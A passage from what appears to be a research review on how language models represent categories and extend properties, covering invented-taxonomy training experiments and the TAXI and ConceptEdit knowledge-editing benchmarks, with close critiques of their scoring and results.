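| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points with SPoSE but only 3 to 5 points with the word-sense measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity "appear to be fundamentally entangled", meaning that the subspace that controls whether a model extends a property responds to both.

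The word "fundamentally" is stronger than the results support. On the mixed questions, the success rate of swaps was within four points of the models' accuracy without intervention. A swap can copy the source's judgement accurately and still fail if that judgement is wrong. The models probably make the most mistakes on the conflicting pairs even without a swap, so some of the fall in success may come from those mistakes. The paper doesn't report accuracy without intervention for these pairs alone. Such mistakes would still show that similarity affects the judgement, but they wouldn't rule out a purer representation of category elsewhere in the model, because DAS searched for only one subspace at a time, at a limited set of layers and tokens.

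### Knowing a category and using it

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions trained further on images and text. The further-trained versions often did better on text questions that required taxonomic knowledge, but their taxonomic knowledge itself did not differ significantly from that of the text-only models. A model can apparently store the fact that a robin is a bird without making full use of it.

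Some of the hesitation about atypical members may be reasonable. "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement, like "birds fly", so it allows exceptions. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested whether models take this into account, using two versions of Qwen3-VL, the only two of ten candidate models that reliably passed their preliminary tests. Both were most likely to extend a property to an individual bear when the premise was about "all bears", less likely for "bears", and least likely for "some bears". Children and adults show the same order. Repeating the similarity experiment with "all birds" would make it clearer which refusals are errors, since every bird must then inherit the property.

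A model may not need to infer familiar properties. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested Pythia and OLMo 3 models on 199 pairs of categories and features, such as airplanes and fast. It checked whether models predicted "fast" more strongly after a phrase with a supporting detail, such as "airplanes with strong engines are", than after "airplanes are". The detail strengthened the prediction 81.9% of the time in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights, but only 49.7% of the time in OLMo 3 32B. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise the basic statement more strongly. If so, experiments with invented properties show how a model can infer a property, but not whether it does so when it has already stored an answer.

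### What this suggests for editing

Rodriguez and colleagues didn't edit any model's knowledge, so any consequence for editing is an inference from their results. The results do strengthen the concern that changing a category label may not be enough to change the properties a model infers. A model edited to classify a labrador as a cat may still infer that it barks, because it still resembles dogs. If only the label changes, the labrador becomes a dissimilar member of its new category, like the hose among garden tools, and a very similar non-member of its old one, like the spear.

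The results don't imply that such an edit must fail. The models still mostly extended properties to dissimilar members, so the new label should have some effect if later layers use it. An edit might also change more than the label. Both similarity measures come from outside the tested models, so neither shows how close an edited labrador would be to a cat in the model's own activations. The researchers suggest measuring how knowledge editing affects the subspaces they found, which would address this question directly.

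## Teaching models an invented taxonomy during training

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and all their properties, then mixed facts about them into the training of existing models, instead of testing finished models with an invented animal or property. They never named a category, and the only sign that two entities belonged together was their shared properties.

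### How shared properties can produce categories

The experiment tests a theory that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out for a much simpler network. Given an item, such as a canary, the network predicts its properties:

*ŷ* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*

Here *x* identifies the item, *h* = *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* is the network's internal representation of it, and *ŷ* has one number for each property. The network is linear, so a single matrix could produce the same predictions, but using two changes the order in which the network learns.

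Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern across items, such as animals versus plants, with a pattern across properties, such as moving versus having roots. Each mode also has a strength, *s*. If the weights start out very small, the network learns a mode in a time roughly proportional to 1/*s*. Broad divisions usually involve more items and properties, so they are stronger and the network learns them first.

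In a variation on their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The mode that all four share has strength √7 ≈ 2.6, the mode that separates animals from plants has strength √3 ≈ 1.7, and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon has strength 1. The table shows the prediction for "can fly" if the network finishes learning each mode before starting the next.

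| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Partway through training, the network predicts flight as strongly for the salmon as for the canary, although no training example shows a salmon flying. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children's belief that worms have bones. A network with only one matrix learns all the modes at about the same time and never goes through this stage.

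The theory also predicts how far a new property spreads once the network has learned the old ones. Suppose training adjusts only the weights for the new property until the network predicts it for item *i*. The prediction for another item *j* is then

(*h<sub>i</sub>* · *h<sub>j</sub>*) / (*h<sub>i</sub>* · *h<sub>i</sub>*)

In the example, a new property of the canary spreads to the salmon at 0.37 and to the oak at 0.14. The network has no separate entry for "animal". The property spreads more to the salmon because canaries and salmon share properties, which makes the salmon's representation more like the canary's.

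It wasn't obvious that this would carry over to language models, which use attention and non-linear steps and learn from ordinary text. Nava and Wyart object that such theories assume supervised training, in which someone supplies the correct properties for each item. The theories leave out the structure of the data, so they don't explain what a model learns just from predicting words.

### Eight entities and no category names

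Sobotka and colleagues arranged their eight entities in a tree, as four pairs within two groups of four. Each pair, each group of four and the full set has its own two properties, so every entity has six. The two members of a pair share all six. Entities in the same group but different pairs share four, and entities in different groups share two.

Each property is a made-up verb and adverb, as in training sentences such as "Studies indicate that bisder gruffles deakly". To test whether a new property spreads within a pair of entities, the researchers gave it to only one of them. For example, they gave bisder an extra "probe" property, "chubbles bragely", which the training text never linked to ruper, the other member of the pair. Each of the six entities outside the pair had its own control property, such as "chubbles rourly". After "ruper chubbles", a model that has learned the grouping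 should favour "bragely" over the six control adverbs.

The researchers took models from two openly published families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and resumed their training from a saved point. In the main experiments, this was step 50,000 of 143,000 for Pythia 160M and step 800,000 of 1.9 million for OLMo 2 1B. Training continued for 10,000 steps on the original training text. During the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained facts about the invented entities, and these facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. The researchers ran each experiment with at least three different sets of invented words.

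### The induction advantage

To measure how much better a property spreads within a pair than from outside it, the researchers defined the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over prompts of [ln *p*(probe | target) − average over controls of ln *p*(control | target)]

The target is the entity that never appeared with the probe property, which here is ruper. The log-probabilities below are invented and cover two prompts. The researchers used twelve prompts, ten of which had wordings that did not appear in the training sentences.

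| Prompt | Probe | Six controls | Average control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is known that ruper chubbles" | −2.0 | −3.1, −2.9, −3.4, −3.0, −3.3, −2.9 | −3.1 | 1.1 |
| "In the past, ruper chubbled" | −2.4 | −3.2, −3.5, −3.1, −3.4, −3.3, −3.3 | −3.3 | 0.9 |

The induction advantage is the average of 1.1 and 0.9, or 1.0. Since *e*<sup>1.0</sup> ≈ 2.7, the model gives "bragely" about 2.7 times the probability of a typical control adverb. The measure is relative, so an advantage of 1.0 could mean probabilities of 27% and 10%, or of 0.27% and 0.1%.

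### Properties spread within a pair

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probability of the probe property rose most for the entity that had it in training. It also rose for the other member of the pair, clearly more than the probabilities of the control properties did. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text and kept only the probe and control properties. The models therefore used the shared properties to group the entities, although they were trained only to predict the next token.

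Once the researchers stopped adding the invented facts, both the facts and the grouping faded within a few hundred steps. In preliminary runs with fewer invented sentences, the models failed to memorise even the facts they saw, so they had nothing to generalise from. Pythia 160M still learned the grouping, but more slowly, when batches were 32 times larger and the invented facts made up only about 0.1% of the tokens.

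The tree is also much tidier than any real taxonomy. It has eight entities and equal branches, and every member has all the properties of its group, so there are no exceptions like the penguin, a bird that can't fly. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this.

### Recovering the tree from activations

If Saxe and colleagues' theory applies to language models, entities with more properties in common should have more similar activations. Sobotka and colleagues took the activation at each entity's last token in layer 8, which is halfway through OLMo 2 1B and two-thirds of the way through Pythia 160M. On average, similarity rose with the number of shared properties. They then used an algorithm to sort the eight activations into pairs and join the pairs into groups of four. The result matched the invented tree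 exactly for OLMo 2 1B and nearly matched it for Pythia 160M. The same procedure failed on the models before the extra training.

The algorithm always produces a balanced tree, so the shape was guaranteed to be right. But eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, even though the published trees come from a single run per model.

This result is consistent with the theory, and Sobotka and colleagues say it validates the theory, but other accounts might also explain it. Entities from the same pair appear with the same verbs and adverbs in the training sentences, so word co-occurrence alone might be enough here too. The paper's clustering test doesn't check the theory's more distinctive prediction, that broad divisions appear before fine ones, because it compares the models only before and after training. The researchers also didn't alter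 the activations to check whether the model uses this arrangement when it extends "chubbles bragely" to ruper.

### More training helps, but more weights do not

Models that had more training before they were trained on the invented facts generally had a larger induction advantage afterward. This held, with a few exceptions, for versions of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B saved from the start to the end of their original training.

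Model size had the opposite effect. With the same invented facts, the induction advantage was smaller in the largest Pythia model tested (2.8 billion weights) than in the smallest (70 million), and smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in the 1B version. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the entities. In line with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps. However, each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference.

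Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a similar trade-off in tiny models trained from scratch. The smallest, with about 1,500 weights, correctly answered sums withheld from its training, such as 5 + 7, while three larger models got them all wrong. But the larger models could memorise 50 capital cities, and the smallest learned only 8% of them. This is weak support, because the smallest model had not learned to add in general. It got every addition wrong when the researchers included numbers from 10 to 19.

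Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, mixed new tasks into the training of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In smaller models, updates for common tasks tended to overwrite what the model had just learned about a rare one. This is compatible with the induction advantage, which concerns a fact that training left out, because Huang and colleagues tested tasks that the models trained on. If the invented facts had been much rarer, perhaps only a large model would have learned enough of them to form groups.

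The size result suggests that a larger model may be more likely to store "labradors bark" separately from the labrador's category. But every model was trained on the same number of invented facts, and larger models are normally trained on more data. Sobotka and colleagues think a larger model might form the groups too if the facts appeared more often in its training.

### Regrouping the same entities

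Sobotka and colleagues tested how models learn a new grouping for entities they already know. They trained models on one tree, then on a second that kept the names but separated the old pairs and gave the new groups new shared properties. For comparison, they trained other copies on the second tree alone. The models trained on both trees ended with a smaller induction advantage on the second. The researchers attribute this to interference from what remained of the earlier grouping.

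That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict between the groupings. The models in the first group had also spent thousands of steps learning other facts about the same names. Training them first on different properties, but with the names in the same groups, would show how much of the difficulty comes from regrouping. The researchers also report that learning the second tree erased the first. Since the invented facts fade within a few hundred steps anyway, much of that loss might have happened without a second tree.

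Editing a finished model to classify labradors as cats could meet similar but probably much stronger interference. The models here were trained on the old groups for only a few thousand steps, whereas text describing labradors as dogs appears throughout a finished model's training.

### When the prompt disagrees with the weights

In another experiment, the models learned only the shared properties during training, and the probe and controls first appeared in the prompt. Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B still extended the probe property to the other member of the pair more readily than they extended the controls. They had learned the grouping from one set of properties and could apply it to another. The researchers left out Pythia 160M because it could not reliably copy a property from earlier in the prompt.

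They then wrote prompts whose facts implied a different grouping from the one in the weights. After a few repetitions of these facts, the models began to extend the probe property mainly to the entity that the prompt grouped with the property's owner, even though they had learned the original grouping over thousands of training steps.

A model that follows a new grouping may still keep the old one in its activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long prompts that arranged familiar words in new patterns. With unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", the activations came to match the new pattern. With the days of the week in a scrambled order, the model followed the new order, but the usual weekly cycle remained the strongest pattern in its activations and the new order appeared only in weaker ones. Activations can also take on a new structure without the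 model using it well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that activations took on the structure given in a prompt about equally well under two prompt formats, but the models' predictions were worse under one of them. It concludes that such representations are "largely inert".

### A label as one more property

In the invented taxonomy, a category is just a pattern of shared properties. No training sentence states that ruper belongs with bisder, so there is no stored category fact that an editor could change on its own. In the simple network of Saxe and colleagues, moving the canary's representation to the salmon's position replaces flying with swimming and leaves growing and moving unchanged. This makes exactly the changes that the new category entails. But an editor can't change the canary's category and keep all its properties, because the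 category consists only of those properties.

Real text also contains explicit category labels. Sobotka and colleagues note that "is an animal" would formally be one more property shared by everything in the group, and that their design could include it, but they did not test this. If they are right, the label would be a seventh shared property for each pair in their tree, and editing it for one member would leave the other six in place.

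Unlike "barks", a category name can be the subject of its own facts in ordinary text, as in "dogs bark", which a labrador can then inherit. Psychologists have a similar dispute about children. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, category names and merely descriptive labels had about the same effect on how 4- and 5-year-olds extended properties, which suggests that a shared label mostly makes things seem more alike. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* cites evidence against this view. 16-month-olds relied on a new word when it was a noun but ignored it when it was an adjective, so they weren't treating it as just another feature.

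In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained a model on explicit category statements. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, replaced the words with nonsense, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short documents about it. From "gruds are a type of abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model should infer that gruds are rony. The model did better on these inferences when the documents were in the prompt than after fine-tuning. The hardest cases were categories for which the documents gave only the broader category they belonged to, and even putting the documents in the prompt helped very little with these.

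After fine-tuning on statements like "birds include eagles", the model was better than chance at recognising that eagles are a type of bird. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that property facts, such as "eagles have wings", also gave it a way to infer this.

Sobotka and colleagues' models could extend a property from shared properties alone, without labels, while in Gemini a label with no other facts behind it had little effect. The studies used different models, training and scoring, so this contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would add "is a" sentences to the invented tree and give some entities a label that conflicts with their properties.

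## Changing a thing's category and checking its properties: TAXI

Sobotka and colleagues' invented taxonomy had shared properties but no category names. Editing a trained model starts with the category name, which is easy to change, and the properties are supposed to change with it. TAXI, short for "taxonomic inference", measures how often they do. Powell and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B one new fact at a time, such as "a cobra is a type of dog", then tested it with multiple-choice questions about the cobra's sound, legs and young.

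### What the test contains

TAXI is a manually written dataset with 41 categories in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, musical instruments and vehicles) and four subjects per category, or 164 subjects in all. Its edits move every subject into each of the other categories in its group. A labrador can become a cow, for example, but not a trumpet. Each of the 32 animals has seven edits and each of the 24 vehicles has five. Across all six groups, there are 976 edits.

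TAXI tests the edits with 9,168 questions about 183 properties. Half of the questions are reversed, giving the property and asking for the subject, which leaves between four and five ordinary questions per edit. After a Siamese cat becomes a dog, for example, the prompt is "A sound a Siamese makes is" and the options are "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. The options include the new property, the old one and a few random alternatives, so guessing would score roughly 25%.

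### Sorting the properties of a cobra and a Siamese

*Edit success* measures whether the new category beats the other options when the model completes the sentence used for the edit. The other two scores come from comparing the property lists of the two categories:

- *Consistency* is the share of correct answers about properties that the new category has and the old one lacks (*P*<sub>new</sub> \ *P*<sub>old</sub>). These properties should change.
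- *Invariance* is the share of correct answers about properties on both lists (*P*<sub>new</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>old</sub>). These should stay as they were.

If an edit turns a cobra into a dog, the cobra should bark, have four legs and have babies called puppies. TAXI's lists for snakes and dogs share no properties, so all ten dog properties belong to the first set and the edit doesn't affect the invariance score. Turning a Siamese into a dog puts properties in both sets, because the lists for cats and dogs partly overlap.

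| Set | Properties |
|---|---|
| Should change | Barks, likes to fetch, baby is a puppy, is a mammal |
| Should stay | Born in a litter, has fur, is domesticated, has four legs, kept as pets, walks |
| Only on the cat list, so not scored | Meows, likes to chase, baby is a kitten, has claws, eats meat |

Suppose the edited model gets only fetching wrong in the first row and only walking wrong in the second. Its consistency is then 3/4, or 75%, and its invariance is 5/6, or 83%.

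One of those answers was already correct before the edit. A Siamese is a mammal, but "is a mammal" is missing from the cat list, so the rule treats it as something that should change. The same error occurs when a labrador becomes a cat, where "has claws" and "eats meat" count as new properties although dogs have both. An unedited model can score points for consistency on such questions just from what it already stores about dogs.

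Both scores also cover only properties of the new category. TAXI therefore measures entailed change fairly directly but misses many side effects. An editor could get full marks by replacing all the model's information about the Siamese with its information about dogs in general, even if this erased facts about the breed's eyes or origins that the edit gave no reason to change. TAXI also doesn't check whether a Persian still meows after the Siamese becomes a dog.

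### The results for Llama-2

Powell and colleagues compared fine-tuning, ROME and in-context editing, starting from the original model each time. The in-context prompt began "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog", or the equivalent for other subjects. These are the scores for ordinary questions.

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
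| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| All property questions | 24% | 31% | 48% | 55% | 87% |

Fine-tuning is the clearest case of an edit that changes little besides the category answer. After fine-tuning, the model chose the new category 98% of the time but gave the properties that should come with it only 23% of the time. With ROME and in-context editing, it gave many more of these properties, though still fewer than half.

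The unedited model scored 78% on invariance, where the edit doesn't change the correct answer, and 14% on consistency, where it does. All three editors also did better on invariance, which Powell and colleagues emphasise, but the change from the unedited model is more informative than the gap between the two scores. ROME raised consistency by 29 points and lowered invariance by 2. In-context editing raised consistency by 33 points and invariance by 13. The rise in invariance means the prompt must have corrected some answers that the unedited model got wrong. Perhaps naming the dog made it easier for the model to retrieve facts about dogs, whether or not cats share them.

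The bottom row of the table also implies that about one question in six concerns a property that should stay, because the unedited model's overall score of 24% is much closer to 14% than to 78%. That's roughly 700 questions across 976 edits. The overall property score therefore mostly measures consistency, and a serious loss of shared properties would barely change it.

### Why the unedited model scores below chance

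The unedited model scores 14% on consistency, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, because it associates Siamese cats with meowing and "meow" is one of the options. Fine-tuning scores 23%, which the researchers point out is no better than chance, but the increase from 14% shows that it does change the model's answers.

General damage to the model from fine-tuning is a poor explanation for the rise from 14% to 23%. If damage had caused the rise by making the model guess more often, the model would have had to guess on about four questions in five. Guessing that often on every kind of question would have reduced invariance to around 35%, but it stayed at 73%.

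More selective damage is harder to rule out. An edit might make "meow" less likely without making "bark" more likely. A model that eliminated "meow" and chose at random among the other three options would be right a third of the time. Such guessing could easily produce fine-tuning's score. ROME and in-context editing score above a third, at 43% and 47%, so at least some of their correct answers probably come from the new category. This estimate assumes that all four options are equally plausible, which won't always be true of real questions.

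Counting how often models choose each wrong answer would settle much of this. A model that still chooses "meow" has kept the old property, and one that switches to "moo" has lost it without gaining the right one. Both answers score zero, and the published averages combine them.

### ROME's failed edits

ROME's consistency score includes the 22% of edits in which the model didn't even choose the new category. There's no reason to expect a Siamese to bark if the model still classifies it as a cat. If properties in those cases stayed at the unedited level of 14%, then consistency *x* among the successful edits satisfies

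0.78*x* + 0.22 × 0.14 = 0.43

which gives *x* ≈ 0.51. On that assumption, a successful ROME edit changes properties slightly more often than the in-context prompt does. The assumption may be wrong, since an edit could shift some properties while just failing to change the category. Anyone with the individual answers could check.

The failures are surprising, because ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one every time in GPT-2 XL. Powell and colleagues used the default settings and suggest that tuning them might help. Another possible cause is ROME's "essence drift" penalty, which works against any edit to a category. Nobody seems to have run TAXI without the penalty.

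With in-context editing, the new category was in the prompt and Llama-2 selected it every time, but consistency was still only 47%. Failed edits can't explain that score, so ROME's modest score doesn't necessarily mean that it changed the category superficially. Llama-2 may just be poor at using a category that conflicts with what it learned about the subject in training. It may also not have learned some of the properties. Asking the same questions about real dogs could help distinguish these explanations. If the model rarely picks "fetch" even for a labrador, we shouldn't expect it to pick "fetch" for a Siamese relabeled as a dog.

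### The comparison with people

Nineteen people in the United States each answered 100 questions drawn from a random subset of the edits. They agreed with the expected answer 86.8% of the time, and the best participant got 95 out of 100. They received the same "imagine" instruction as the in-context prompt, so the fairest comparison in the table is between people (86%) and in-context prompting (47%). Comparing people with ROME is less direct because ROME edits the model's weights instead of giving it an instruction.

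Even the fairest comparison gives people an advantage over the model. Powell and colleagues told participants beforehand to assume that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, and gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and therefore has scales and swims. The model's prompt contained only the sentence about the subject and its category. People also saw all the options side by side, whereas the model was scored on the probability it gave to each continuation. Rerunning the test with the inheritance rule in the prompt would show how much of the 39-point gap comes from the instructions.

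The explanation also makes the human score weaker evidence for the rule itself, because people who can apply property inheritance when told to might not choose that interpretation unprompted.

The questions take little reasoning once the rule is clear. In one, participants had to imagine that a Martin D-28 was a kind of trumpet and say whether it had three valves, 17 pads, six strings or 88 keys. Someone who doesn't know that a Martin D-28 is a guitar can answer by thinking only about trumpets. Ignoring the subject is a good strategy for a person on every question in TAXI. Llama-2 apparently didn't ignore it, which would be useful in other settings.

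### Common and rare subjects

Half of the subjects have common names, such as labrador, and half have rare ones, such as Pekingese. The common names appear about ten times as often in Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens of text. If a model stores "labradors bark" separately because that fact appeared often in its training text, a labrador's properties should be harder to change than a Pekingese's. Sobotka and colleagues found that entities keep a residue of their earlier grouping, which supports the same prediction if more training on the old category leaves more residue.

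| Consistency | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 13% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 86% |
| Rare subjects | 15% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 87% |

The evidence is thin for Powell and colleagues' conclusion that rare subjects are easier to edit. Rare subjects already scored 2 points higher before any edit, perhaps because the model was less sure of their original properties. Subtracting those 2 points reduces ROME's advantage on rare subjects from 5 points to 3, and leaves fine-tuning with a 1-point advantage and in-context editing with a 1-point disadvantage. The figures have no error margins, and each row is based on only 82 subjects, whose questions are not independent of one another.

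The comparison also doesn't test typicality in the sense that matters for similarity, because a Pekingese is rare in text but still a fairly ordinary dog, unlike a penguin among birds. Rodriguez and colleagues' results suggest that similarity might keep the old properties from changing. One could test this with TAXI by comparing its edits between similar categories, such as dog to cat, with its edits between dissimilar ones, such as dog to bee. Average consistency was similar across TAXI's six groups, but those averages don't show whether similar and dissimilar pairs within a group differ.

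### Reversed questions

A reversed question puts the category or property before the subject, as in "One type of cow is a", where the correct answer after the edit is "labrador".

| Reversed questions | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Consistency | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Invariance | 10% | 21% | 100% |

ROME's edit takes effect only when the model processes "labrador", and in a reversed question the model has to predict that word first. Powell and colleagues give the same explanation for fine-tuning, though it fits less well because fine-tuning isn't tied to one subject's key. With both methods, the edited model classifies a labrador as a cow but doesn't include labradors among the kinds of cow, although for people these are the same fact.

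The perfect in-context scores are suspicious because they beat what people scored on the easier ordinary questions. The researchers suspect that the models are simply repeating "labrador" from the prompt, since language models readily repeat recent words. They suggest that this may also have inflated in-context editing scores on RippleEdits, an older test of facts that should follow from an edit. *PropMEND* later lent this some support by finding that, for 31.9% of its RippleEdits test questions about such facts, the answer appeared word for word in the edit.

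### Newer editors and models

Nobody seems to have published TAXI scores for newer models or editors, so the results still describe one model from 2023. A current model might do far better with the in-context prompt, since the task is easy for anyone who follows the instruction. It's less clear that a better model would make weight editing more consistent, because the editor still changes the weights to produce one answer to one prompt.

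Later tests of other kinds of fact suggest the difficulty remains. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editor of the same name, made 100 edits from RippleEdits to facts about well-known entities. Facts that followed logically from the edit were correct 26% of the time with SUIT, 21% with AlphaEdit and 19% with MEMIT. Other facts about the same subject, which should have stayed the same, were correct 50%, 60% and 22% of the time, respectively. These numbers aren't comparable with TAXI's because the questions and scoring differ. But the newer editors again did better at keeping facts than at changing those that depended on the edit.

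On Llama-2 7B, *SAKE* (2025) got better RippleEdits scores than ROME and MEMIT by steering activations instead of changing weights. Activation steering would be an obvious method to try on TAXI. *ThinkEval* (Baser, 2026) tested whether five weight editors, including ROME and AlphaEdit, remove the old facts that an edit implies are false. The editors struggled to do this while preserving related knowledge.

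*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) edited facts at the top, middle and bottom of hierarchies in models including some from the Llama 3 family. It found that edits tended to spread too far and accidentally alter related facts, especially at lower levels. This is compatible with TAXI's results, because TAXI tests only the edited subject and couldn't have detected the spread. An edit can change the labrador's own properties too little and the poodle's too much. ROME's formula allows for this combination, since similar keys receive part of the same change.

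TAXI's edit success rates may not hold for broader kinds either, because TAXI always edits something specific, such as a breed or a model of guitar. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) found that edits to abstract concepts succeeded less often than edits to more specific ones, and attributed this to the abstract concepts being more perplexing to models.

### Category statements among the properties

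TAXI's property lists for animals include some category statements: "is a mammal" for dogs and cows, "is an aves" for birds and "is an insect" for bees. The published scores average these with properties like "has fur" and "barks", so they can't show whether an edit affects the two kinds of property differently.

Category statements are too few to affect the averages much. Powell and colleagues printed the lists for seven of the eight animal categories, and 4 of the 66 entries are category statements. Each category receives 28 edits, so if every entry becomes one question per edit, 112 of the 1,848 questions (6%) are about categories. Only eight of those concern a category that should stay the same, which is too few for a score to mean much, and all eight come from edits that turn dogs into cows or cows into dogs.

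The data are public, so a reanalysis could start with what exists:

1. Label each of the 183 properties as a category ("is an insect"), a part or covering ("has wings"), a behaviour ("buzzes") or something else ("kept as pets"). At least two people should do this independently.
2. Remove questions whose answer was already true before the edit, such as whether a Siamese is a mammal, and merge near-duplicates such as "flies" and "can fly".
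3. Score the same questions before and after each edit, using only edits that changed the category, and record whether each wrong answer is the old property or a random alternative.
4. Compare the labels within each edit, and calculate error margins by resampling whole subjects, because the seven edits to a labrador are not seven independent experiments.

If this showed that "is an insect" follows a change of category more often than "has wings" does, the wording of the sentences might explain the difference. "A labrador is an" looks much more like the sentence used for the edit than "A labrador has" does, and an editor tuned to that sentence might also affect similarly worded ones. The difference alone would therefore not show that the model stores category facts together and property facts elsewhere.

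Hampton observed that "birds have wings" can be rewritten as a statement about the class of winged things. To test the effect of wording, new questions could ask about the same property in both forms, as "has wings" and "is a winged animal". If the second form changed more often than the first, the wording would be responsible, since the property is the same. If both forms changed equally often but less often than "is an insect", the difference would more likely be between categories and properties. The test would also need more questions about broad kinds, such as reptiles and vertebrates, and enough edits that leave the broad kind unchanged to measure side effects.

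## Changing what a category means and checking its members: ConceptEdit and RelEdit

TAXI moves one thing into a different category without changing the categories themselves. An edit can instead change what a category means without mentioning any of its members. A definition gives the properties that decide what belongs to a category, so if a model uses the definition to determine membership, a single edit to it should change many "is a" facts.

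The two old theories of human memory lead to different predictions in this case. In Collins and Quillian's network, changing the properties of "dog" would change what labradors inherit, but labradors would still be dogs. In a feature model, labradors should stop counting as dogs once their features no longer match those of the category.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, expect the second outcome. They argue that a person who learns a new definition of Camelidae, the family of camels and llamas, can conclude that llamas no longer belong to it, without relearning anything about each animal. They built a dataset called ConceptEdit to test whether edited models do the same.

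### How ConceptEdit redefines a category

ConceptEdit contains 452 categories and 8,767 members from DBpedia, a database that arranges kinds of things in a tree, with definitions from the knowledge base Wikidata. Each edit replaces a category's definition with another category's. "Military person" normally means someone who serves in an organised armed force. One edit redefines it as someone who rides in horse races, the definition of a jockey. Another redefines it as a place of any size in which people live, the definition of a settlement. "Military person" and "jockey" share a superclass, the broadest kind above them in the tree, while "settlement" belongs to a different one. The dataset has 22 superclasses and includes one swap within a superclass and one across superclasses for nearly every category.

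After each edit, the researchers ask whether a member of the original category still belongs to it. The prompt starts with two worked examples, one answered "Yes" and one "No". With *m* as 1 if the model accepts the member and 0 if it rejects it,

instance change = average of (*m*<sub>before</sub> − *m*<sub>after</sub>)

If a model accepts nine out of ten members before the edits and six afterwards, the score is 90% − 60% = 30%. The score can be negative if the edits make the model accept members it used to reject. Allowing for rounding, all the published scores are multiples of 1/452, so each edit apparently contributes just one member.

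The table shows results for the chat version of Llama-2 7B with swaps within a superclass. For in-context editing, the prompt begins with the new definition.

| | New definition | New definition, rephrased prompt | Unrelated definitions unchanged | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
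| In-context | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% |

After fine-tuning, the model scored perfectly on the new definitions, but the net change in its answers about members was three out of 452. ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the membership answers, though their scores for the definitions were lower.

The definition scores are more lenient than they look. They measure the share of the definition's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one, so a model can score well and still drift away from the definition when it writes freely. Wang and colleagues therefore also had Llama-2 write its own definitions, and GPT-4 judged whether each was closer to the new definition or the old one. After fine-tuning, 366 were closer to the new definition and 71 to the old. So fine-tuning did change most of the definitions, and lenient scoring does not explain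 why it failed to change the members.

### Why the members mostly stayed

These results fit stored category links better than membership derived from a definition. But an edit that makes a model output thirteen new tokens after "The definition of publisher is" may not change whatever the model uses to identify a publisher. Fine-tuning could have taught it only to produce that sentence.

Wang and colleagues suggest that category definitions and memberships may also rely on different parts of the network. They traced the publisher example through Llama-2. When the model had to name a particular publisher's category, MLP layers mattered most at the early site and attention at the late one, much as in Meng and colleagues' traces of ordinary facts. For the definition of "publisher", attention mattered at the early site too. When the prompt named both the member and the category, the strong attention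 effects moved to the first ten layers. Wang and colleagues think this might explain why editors that target MLP layers change definitions more easily than memberships.

The comparison changes the prompt's wording, the corrupted words and the length of the answer at once, and wording alone can move a peak by several layers. Word order is a simpler obstacle. In "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?", the model processes the member's name before it reaches "publisher", where ROME's edit mainly takes effect. To reject the member, the model then has to compare the new meaning with its stored information about Victoria University Press in the remaining layers.

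### Many definitions in a row

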